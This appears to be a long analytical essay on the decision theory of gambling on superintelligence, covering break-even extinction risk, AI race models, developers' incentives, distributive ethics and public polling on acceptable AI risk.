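In the first two rows, the baseline is 1 for certain. In the second row, one failure in ten leads to a future at −10. In the third, declining has a 95% chance of a future as good as success and a 5% chance of one at −18, which averages to 1. A person who maximises expected utility breaks even at the same risk as in the first row. The cautious person will accept an 84% risk of extinction in the third row, because launching rules out the future at −18.

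A low view of the present and a strong aversion to risk therefore do not always conflict. Someone who expects ordinary politics to end in a permanent tyranny might favour launching a superintelligence out of caution. But they would need to believe that the superintelligence could not create or entrench such a tyranny itself, and that possibility is hard to rule out.

### Unknown probabilities

Pettigrew's donor knows the odds, but forecasts about superintelligence conflict, and there is no record of past launches to check them against. People who are averse to ambiguity dislike gambles with unknown probabilities more than gambles with known ones.

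Daniel Ellsberg demonstrated this attitude in 1961 with an imaginary urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes out than if a black one does. But they would rather win on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The first choice suggests they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests they think it is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. Both of the bets they choose have known odds, one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. This pattern breaks the same rule as Allais's gambles, since adding a prize for yellow to both bets should not change which is better.

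Maxmin expected utility, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, fits these choices. A person following it calculates each option's expected utility under every probability they can't rule out, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. In the urn, the chance of black could be as low as zero, so they choose red. The chance of red or yellow could be as low as one third, so they choose black or yellow.

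Now let success be worth 2, the baseline 1 and doom 0, and suppose the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Someone who uses the middle figure, 35%, values the launch at 1.3 and goes ahead. Someone who follows the maxmin rule uses 60%, values the launch at 0.8 and declines. They disagree because the break-even risk, 50%, lies between the two figures they use. If success were worth 10, the break-even risk would be 90%, and both would launch.

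This example treats the baseline chance of reaching a good future by waiting as known, but nobody knows that either. Suppose a planner takes two hypotheses seriously. Under the first, superintelligence is very dangerous but the world is otherwise stable. Under the second, superintelligence is fairly safe but the world is otherwise fragile.

| Chance of a good future | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
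| Dangerous AI, stable world | 40% | 96% |
| Safer AI, fragile world | 80% | 30% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 63% |
| Lowest | 40% | 30% |

A planner who thinks the hypotheses equally likely should wait, though the margin is small, but one who follows the maxmin rule should launch, because the worst case for waiting is worse than the worst case for launching. Aversion to ambiguity counts against waiting here, since the planner is less sure what waiting would lead to.

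A planner using the maxmin rule here judges launching as if AI were very dangerous and waiting as if AI were fairly safe, although both can't be true. Another cautious planner could instead compare the options within each hypothesis and minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. That loss is 56 percentage points for launching and 50 for waiting, so the second planner should wait, whereas the maxmin planner would launch given the same information.

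The maxmin choice would also change if the lowest figure for waiting rose from 30% to just above 40%. So anyone who argues that humanity should wait because the odds of a launch are unknown has to estimate how badly waiting could go. Researchers have put much less effort into that question than into the probability of doom.

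## Who decides, and who bears the risk

The planners in these examples weigh the gamble on everyone's behalf. In reality, the executives, researchers and investors of a few companies will make the choice, along with any officials able to stop them. They have their own lives and fortunes at stake, so their break-even risks can differ greatly from the public's.

### One life against a fortune

Someone who counts only personal outcomes can lose at most their own life, but their possible gains have no such limit. If an AI catastrophe kills eight billion people, the other deaths add nothing to that person's loss, just as a shareholder in a bankrupt company loses no more than the price of the shares.

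Suppose life now is worth 1 to everyone and death is worth 0. A citizen who values success at 1.2 would accept a risk of up to 0.2/1.2, or 17%. An owner or founder who values it at 3 would accept up to 2/3, or 67%. Even if the two agree about how good life is now and how likely doom is, at Irving's 50% the owner would launch and the citizen would object. At Hubinger's 10% both would accept. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI, and so values success at only 1.05, would object to any risk above about 5%.

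Some developers have enormous sums at stake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). In a 2017 note quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Elon Musk's lawyers presented the note as evidence of greed. Brockman disputed that reading and told the jury that the founders needed a for-profit company to support their mission, according to the Miami Herald. The note shows that he was interested in money, but not how much risk he would accept to get it.

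Money alone can't easily explain a break-even risk of 67%. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, someone who already consumes $400,000 a year should refuse even unlimited wealth at any risk above 1.4%. An owner who would accept far more must either value money differently or expect something else from success, such as centuries of life. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as personal reasons to hurry. Curiosity can be a reason too. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who feared how governments would use AI, kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Soares and Yudkowsky say that some people privately admit they would risk everyone's life for a small chance of immortality for themselves and their loved ones. They don't name anyone, so it is hard to know how common this is. Such a motive would be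 stronger for an older founder, who has fewer years to lose.

Concern for other people can greatly lower the risk the owner would accept. Suppose the owner also cares about four relatives, each half as much as themselves, and success would be worth 1.2 to each relative. The baseline is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, success is worth 3 + 4 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, and the break-even risk falls from 67% to 44%. If the owner instead cares about eight billion strangers, each a billionth as much as themselves, the break-even risk is 29%. At a millionth, it is 17%, the same as the citizen's. If concern added up across people, even very slight altruism would cancel the effect of private gains. But most people's concern doesn't add up this way, and few feel that a million deaths are a million times worse than one.

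Altruism can also make someone willing to accept more risk. Suppose the citizen cares as much about their dying mother as about themselves, and her remaining life is worth 0.1 without superintelligence but 1.2 with it. Together their lives are worth 1.1 now and 2.4 after success, so the citizen's break-even risk rises from 17% to 54%. If the citizen cared instead about a healthy child whose life would improve as much as their own, the break-even risk would stay at 17%.

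Some people act against their private incentives. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept some financial interest in the race. Resignations like his may make the companies more willing to take risks, because they leave the decisions to people who are less troubled by the danger.

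But the people who stay do not necessarily think the risk is small. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most to gain are also the most concerned, and they continue anyway. Marks attributed their continuing partly to commercial pressure and partly to fear of "less responsible" competitors.

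### When someone else will build it

A company that fears a rival will build superintelligence anyway compares the risk of building it with the risk of letting the rival do so, rather than with the present world. Coxon described this reasoning in his resignation post, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly.

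Suppose the rival is certain to launch if the company declines. Let q be the risk in the rival's launch and V the value of the rival's success to the person deciding. Declining is then worth (1 − q)V, and with doom at zero the break-even risk becomes

p* = 1 − (1 − q)V/U.

The formula no longer includes the value of present life. The table applies the formula to an altruist who values success equally no matter who achieves it, to the owner in the earlier example, who would be an ordinary citizen if the rival won, and to an official who thinks a world run by the rival would be barely better than extinction.

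| Risk in the rival's launch | Altruist (U = 2, V = 2) | Owner (U = 3, V = 1.2) | Hostile official (U = 2, V = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% |

With no rival and a baseline of 1, the altruist would break even at a 50% risk. Against a careful rival, the altruist launches only if their own system's risk is below 20%. Against a reckless one, they would launch a system with a 79% chance of killing everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race could tolerate a double-digit risk if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The last column suggests that an official who hated the rival enough would tolerate almost any risk.

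The formula assumes that launching first prevents the rival's launch. If the rival launches later anyway, and the first system does nothing to make that launch safer, humanity has to survive both. With risks of 20% and 50%, the chance of surviving both is 40%, which is lower than the 50% chance of surviving the rival's launch alone. A responsible company that joins the race therefore needs some way to stop its rivals or make their launches safer.

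### How far teams cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety teams would sacrifice in a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s, and otherwise its AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

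Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because the AI succeeds with probability s, and success is worth e more to the team that achieves it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

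se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The next table gives the results of the model's formulas for μ = 2, where skill matters more.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
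| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the danger. The danger rises when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win safely.

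This model leaves out the present world because no team can choose to keep it, so how much a team values life as it is doesn't affect how far it cuts safety. The model also assumes that safety slows a team down. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict, arguing that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

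Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the speed of AI development instead of safety precautions. Three labs choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss. In the main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, extends this period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. That payoff excludes effects on anyone outside the labs, so even purely selfish labs could benefit from agreeing to slow down.

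Gan also separates the two causes of the race. If the commercial prize did not depend on arriving early, but each lab still ignored the losses it imposed on the others, the risk would be 12%. If each lab counted the full harm its research could do to the others, but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a published scenario and set the intensity of competition to match them. They still suggest that making developers bear more of the losses would not be enough while being first remains so valuable.

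An experimental race gives some support to this emphasis on competition. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

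The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions, that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. If developers behave similarly, their willingness to race is weak evidence of how highly they value present life. But participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not show how people would act if losing could kill everyone.

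### When better safety backfires

Governments can also have private reasons to hurry. In Binder's timing model, a selfish actor replaces humanity's background risk with its own yearly chance of being destroyed. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch when the launch risk reached about 9%. Humanity, with a background risk of 0.1%, should wait until it fell to 0.9%.

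Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could make extinction more likely. Suppose the launch risk is 30% today, and a government controls the launch decision until an international body takes over in five years. The launch risk will still be about 18% by then, so the government will not yet have launched. The international body can wait until the launch risk falls to 0.9%, and the total chance of extinction, including 33 years of background risk, is about 4%. If someone instead publishes a technique today that cuts the launch risk to 8%, the government launches immediately, and the chance of extinction doubles to 8%.

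If the international body already controlled the decision, the same technique would lower the total risk from 4% to about 3%. It would also help a little if no such body ever formed, because without the technique the government would launch about 12 years later at a risk of about 9%. The technique therefore backfires only if someone releases it before the body takes control, and the body would have taken control before the government launched without the technique.

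Gan's model produces a milder version of the same effect. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the benefit. For the same reason, Gan expects the labs to slow little under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

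### Is the race inevitable?

The belief that someone else will build superintelligence can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two labs both value success at 2, whoever achieves it, the present world at 1, and extinction at 0. Each thinks its own system has a 60% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 70% chance. To each lab, its own launch is worth 0.8 and its rival's is worth 0.6, so both would prefer that nobody launch. But a lab that holds back may see its rival launch anyway. If it puts the probability of that at h, holding back is worth 0.6h + (1 − h), which is less than 0.8 when h is above 50%. So two labs with these values and estimates of the danger will wait if each thinks the other will probably wait too, but will race if each thinks the other will probably launch.

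*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which talk of an arms race justifies the behaviour that makes each side insecure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the United States has no urgent need to race if other countries, such as China, are not planning to build AGI quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Musk has indicated he takes part because he thinks superintelligence would arrive without him. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He also told Axios that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead.

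This reply is weaker for a lab acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. A lab can therefore race and sincerely ask for limits on everyone, including itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown. This fits both a lab that would welcome a common rule and one that only wants to win.

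Governments can monitor their rivals better than companies can, which could lower h. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the two-lab example, self-interest leads to a moratorium only because both sides think the risk is above their 50% break-even point. If they put the risk at 30%, each would value a launch at 1.4 and go ahead even if it had no rivals.

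### Priority to the worse off

If a government or international body did control the decision, it would have to take into account people with very different levels of present welfare. Suppose success is worth 2 to each of five people, whose present lives are worth 0.2, 0.4, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Their break-even risks are 90%, 80%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A unanimity rule would permit a launch only up to a risk of 10%, and majority voting would permit it up to 30%. Maximizing total expected welfare would permit it up to 46%, because the two people with the worst lives have so much to gain. At a risk of 40%, a utilitarian would therefore launch even though three of the five people would oppose it.

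Policy analysts often give extra weight to the people whose lives are worst, a view called prioritarianism. A $100 bill usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, which is a reason for anyone to give it to the poor person. But even if a rich person without cash needed the money just as much for a taxi, prioritarians would prefer to help the poor person. Bostrom does not argue for prioritarianism, but he works out that it would favour developing AI faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and often can't wait.

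Poor countries have younger populations, which might seem to give poor people more time to wait. Bostrom replies that youth narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between poor and rich countries but does not close it. Much also depends on whether a long life makes someone better off:

- If people with few years left are worse off, the old get extra weight, which favours an early launch.
- If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young get extra weight, which favours waiting.
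- If a person's total lifespan is what matters, the answer depends on whose lives will be shortest. In rich countries Bostrom expects this to be people now around 80, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.

He rejects counting only the years already lived. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old had a disease that would kill both at 30, and there were only one dose of a medicine that would let either live to 50, the 10-year-old would not seem to have a stronger claim to it.

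The case for speed also depends on whether planners give extra weight to the worse off before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose half of humanity has lives worth 0.5 and the other half has lives worth 1.5. Success would bring everyone to 2, and doom would leave everyone at zero. Without any priority for the worse off, the break-even risk is 50%. If a prioritarian takes the square root of each person's expected welfare, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off, the break-even risk rises slightly, to 53%. If they instead take the square root of each person's welfare in each outcome and then average over the outcomes, it falls to 32%, because this method also gives extra weight to people whom doom would leave worse off than anyone is today.

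### Whether the gains reach them

The argument also assumes that success would help the people whose low welfare justified the risk. Bostrom leaves this outside the scope of his paper. He notes only that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people directly involved in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory.

Suppose success raises the worse-off half from 0.5 to only 0.8, and the better-off half from 1.5 to 3.2. Average welfare after success is 2, so a utilitarian still breaks even at 50%. But the break-even risk falls from 75% to 38% for the worse-off half and rises from 25% to 53% for the better-off half. The worse-off are now the more cautious group, even though their present lives are no better. Anyone who accepts a high risk for the sake of the worse-off needs a reason to expect them to share in the gains.

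New medicines have often reached poor people late. Effective combination therapy for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but seven years later few of the Africans who needed it were receiving it. Many of the old and sick people who are supposed to need a fast launch most would die during a delay like that. Superintelligence might make treatments so cheap that they spread much faster, but only if whoever controlled the technology allowed it.

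### Consent

A heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life. As far as Soares and Yudkowsky know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, or asked the families whether they agree. Scher and colleagues quote a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe.

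Neither a launch nor a ban could get unanimous consent, because some people would refuse any launch and some dying people would object to a ban. Opponents of a launch can answer that people need permission to expose others to a new danger, but not to withhold a treatment that doesn't exist yet. This argument depends on the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them, to which utilitarians give little weight.

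People also impose risks on each other without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and most societies accept this because the risk is small and nearly everyone benefits from roads. But traffic kills about one person in 7,000 worldwide each year, and a 10% risk of extinction is about 700 times as high. Scher and colleagues call such a risk unacceptable, pointing out that societies already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Those dangers usually come with more modest benefits, so the comparison does not prove that no gain could justify a 10% risk of extinction. It does suggest that a few companies should not be able to accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

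### Dying together or separately

Someone who cares only about their own survival does not care how many others would die at the same time. Jones's planner takes this view, and so treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population. If eight billion people each faced an independent 10% risk, about 800 million would die, give or take about 27,000, whereas under a single shared risk either everyone or no one would die.

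Harsanyi's theorem supports Jones's approach. One of its conditions is that society must be indifferent between two options if every individual is. A person who cares only about their own survival is indifferent between a 10% chance of dying alone and a 10% chance of dying with everyone else. If everyone is like this, society must be indifferent too. A planner who rejected this might choose certain death for a random 11% of people over a 10% chance of extinction. That would raise each person's risk of death from 10% to 11%, against everyone's wishes.

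The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found a reason to treat the two differently in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), but it favours the shared risk. Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p₁ and p₂, and society cares only about how many of them die. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the social value of zero, one and two deaths. The expected value is

u₀ + (p₁ + p₂)(u₁ − u₀) + p₁p₂(u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂).

A 20% risk to one person and a 10% risk to each of two people both give 0.2 expected deaths, but sharing the risk equally raises p₁p₂ from 0 to 1%. If a society prefers to share the risk, u₀ − 2u₁ + u₂ must therefore be positive for it, which means that the average of u₀ and u₂ is greater than u₁. It must then prefer a 50% chance that both people die to the certain death of one. On these assumptions, a society cannot both favour spreading risks equally and make a special effort to avoid large disasters.

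The economist Marc Fleurbaey reached a similar result by a different route in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010). If a lottery will kill exactly one person in ten, a government knows in advance how many people will die but not who. Everyone might accept the lottery, but only because they don't know who will die. Fleurbaey therefore thinks a government need not defer to their unanimous preference. It should judge how good each final outcome would be, taking inequality into account, and then average over the outcomes.

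Fleurbaey accounts for inequality by finding the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If we use the square root again, a world in which 90% of people have lives worth 1 and the rest have died is as good as one in which everyone has 0.9², or 0.81. A 10% chance of extinction leaves no inequality in either outcome, so its value is 0.9. On this measure, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 19% chance that everyone dies. The method also raises the break-even risk in the earlier example from 32% back to 53%, because it penalises inequality between people but not a risk they all share.

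The common feeling that extinction is *worse* than the same expected number of separate deaths must therefore have another source. The obvious one is the loss of what people value besides their own and others' present lives, including future generations and everything they hope will outlast them. If people care about these things, they are not indifferent between dying alone and dying with everyone else, and respecting their preferences no longer leads to Jones's conclusion. Suppose each person values humanity's survival half as much as their own life. A 10% chance of extinction is then as bad as the certain death of 15% of people. If success would double the value of each person's own life, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 40%. People would have to value humanity's survival nine times as much as their own lives for the break-even risk to fall to 9%, just below Hubinger's estimate.

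## What people say they would accept

Few people have publicly named the largest extinction risk they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Some readers took it for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the danger was so low. The two are easy to confuse because Aaronson also gave a forecast in the same post, a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution.

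If extinction is given a value of zero, a 2% limit on acceptable risk means that the answers would make the world about 2% better, which is believable for knowledge alone. The Faust parameter doesn't cover cures, wealth or longer lives, so it is not a limit on the risk Aaronson would accept for a full utopia.

Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the American atomic bomb project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of a bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Later writers often mistook this limit for the calculated chance of disaster. Compton also wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking the end of humanity. If extinction is worth zero, his limit implies that winning the war would improve the future by only 0.0003%, which he can't have believed. He must have valued extinction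 far below zero, or refused to include it in an expected-value calculation.

Elon Musk is at the high end. In 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20%, and said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. This implies he would accept at least that much risk, though he may have been assuming he couldn't stop the race to build AI. By September 2026 he was among the industry figures calling for a slowdown.

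No representative survey seems to have asked people how much extinction risk they would accept in exchange for cures, wealth or a longer life. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers ask patients what risk of death they would accept to be cured. Mark Thompson, in *Willingness to Pay and Accept Risks to Cure Chronic Disease* (1986), asked 247 people with rheumatoid arthritis this question. On average, they said they would accept a 27% risk. By the break-even formula, they valued life with arthritis at about 73% of life without it. These patients were risking only their own lives, though, not their families' lives.

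### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. In the same poll, 48% said that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted developers to continue because of the benefits.

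The first three groups add up to 63%, so at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity and still did not choose a pause. Some of them may have been undecided, but the result suggests that a sizeable minority will tolerate a danger they take seriously.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, gave four options for the pace of development. It found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. But in a survey by Blue Rose Research, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Much of the gap between 30% and 58% probably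 comes from whether the survey offered slowing down as an option.

Slowing AI development is popular under almost any wording. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of four points, found that 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

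None of these answers gives a break-even risk. People who expect a slower path to bring the same benefits give up little by choosing it, but they might still accept a high risk if the only alternative were never getting those benefits. The questions also don't state the odds, so respondents have to assume their own. Someone who chooses a pause may think that disaster is likely, that success would add little, or that no company should make this decision. The last reason may be common, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

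### Do people want the prize?

Most arguments for the gamble take for granted that people would welcome success. Blue Rose Research tested this by asking slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to be representative of adults, about futures that AI companies describe as good. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

- 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.
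- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

These answers are evidence about U, the value of success. If someone thinks the promised future would be worse than the present, U is below B and the break-even risk is negative. With the present at 1 and the promised future at 0.9, it is −0.1/0.9, or −11%, so they should refuse the gamble even if it were safe. A lower opinion of the present doesn't change this as long as they still prefer it to the promised future. With values of 0.5 and 0.45, the break-even risk is still −11%. Teslo concludes that developers are asking the public to take a 10% chance of extinction for a future that most people find unappealing.

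This conclusion is tentative because the questions covered work, power and the legal status of AI, not everything success might bring. A person could dread unemployment and still want a cure for their cancer. If cures and longer life added 0.5 to a baseline of 1, and losing work and control subtracted 0.3, success would be worth 1.2 and the break-even risk would be 17%. If the losses were 0.6 instead, success would be worth 0.9 and no risk would be acceptable.

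Other surveys suggest that Americans expect both benefits and harms from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% at least somewhat agreed that scientific and technological uses of AI will improve the average person's life, and 34.9% that they will make it worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found both optimism and worry. But people who expect AI to make life better may not expect it to become twice as good. Someone who expects AI to improve the average life by 5% should refuse any risk of catastrophe above about 5%.

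People may also reject a world without work mainly because it is unfamiliar. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. Anyone who thinks that less of something would be bad should ask whether more of it would be good, and if not, why the present amount is best. Few people would want to double their working hours, so someone who opposes a workless world needs a reason for preferring roughly today's amount of work. Vague unease about change would not pass the test, but many people have a reason that would. Wages give ordinary people bargaining power, and Teslo suspects that respondents sensed how much of it they would lose.

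### Do people with worse lives accept more risk?

If a low baseline makes people accept more risk, support for the gamble should be higher among people who are poor, old, sick or dissatisfied. Bostrom predicts the same for the first three groups. Nobody has asked a representative sample about the gamble itself, so the available evidence is indirect.

Differences by income, at least within countries, mostly count against the idea that worse-off people will accept more AI risk. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Developing AI was supported by 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% of those with incomes below $30,000. Poorer people may have expected to lose their jobs while others collected the profits, in which case they put a low value on AI's success as well as on the present.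 The survey is also eight years old, and it asked about AI in general rather than a chance of extinction.

Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. In the polling company Ipsos's 2024 *AI Monitor*, 83% of Chinese respondents and 80% of Indonesians said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of the Dutch. But this is weak evidence that lower welfare is the cause, because people in fast-growing economies have seen new technology raise their incomes within their lifetimes, and online samples in poorer countries include too many educated city dwellers.

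Economists find the same split in attitudes to ordinary gambles. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), by Armin Falk and colleagues, describes the Global Preferences Survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked people how willing they were to take risks, and had them choose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger one. Many of the most risk-tolerant populations were in Africa and the Middle East, and Western Europeans were fairly cautious. Within countries, however, richer people tend to take more risks than poorer ones. Ranoua Bouchouicha and Ferdinand Vieider named this contrast the "risk-income paradox" in 2019.

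Poor people have good reason to be careful, because a small loss can do them more damage. A farmer with no savings who bets on a new crop and loses may not be able to feed the family, while a rich investor who loses the same share of their wealth can wait for the next opportunity. Johannes Haushofer and Ernst Fehr, in *On the psychology of poverty* (2014), add that poverty causes stress and unhappiness, which can make people less willing to take risks. The simple model, which treats a poor person as someone with less to lose, leaves out both effects.

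These bets risk money, though, while the AI gamble risks death. A poor woman could refuse to risk her harvest and still accept a larger chance of dying for a large gain than a richer one would, because her life contains fewer of the things money buys. The relevant evidence is how the value of a statistical life changes with income. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that a 10% higher income raises it by 5% to 7% in the United States and by about 10% elsewhere. In Jones's model, the estimate for other countries would remove the difference in accepted risk between rich and poor countries, because people everywhere would value a year of life at the same multiple of their own consumption. The American estimate would reverse the model's prediction, so richer Americans would accept more risk than poorer ones for a given rate of growth.

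Age gives the prediction little support either. Falk and colleagues found that willingness to take risks generally declines as people get older. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they also seem to dislike risk more, so the two effects could cancel out. Gallup (2026) offers some evidence in the predicted direction, reporting that Americans, especially young adults, have become cooler towards AI this year. But young people's worries about jobs could explain this just as well as the decades of life they stand to lose.

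The prediction holds up better for health. For *Attitudes to chemotherapy* (1990), Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked cancer patients and healthy people of similar age and background whether they would accept a gruelling course of treatment. About half of the patients would have accepted it for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with about a fifth of the healthy group. Bostrom's surgical patient reasons the same way. People who are ill have a much worse baseline, so they will accept a great deal of suffering for a remote chance of escaping it.

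Studies of life satisfaction disagree, perhaps because they measure different kinds of risk. Robert Goudie and colleagues reasoned that happy people have more to lose by dying and so should take more care. In *Happiness as a Driver of Risk-avoiding Behaviour* (2014), they found that Americans who were more satisfied with life were more likely to wear seatbelts, and that in a separate group, more satisfied people had fewer road accidents several years later. But in a German survey of about 22,000 people, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that people who called themselves willing to take risks tended to be more satisfied. Risk-taking in that survey included careers, sports and investments, and a confident person might readily change jobs but still wear a seatbelt.

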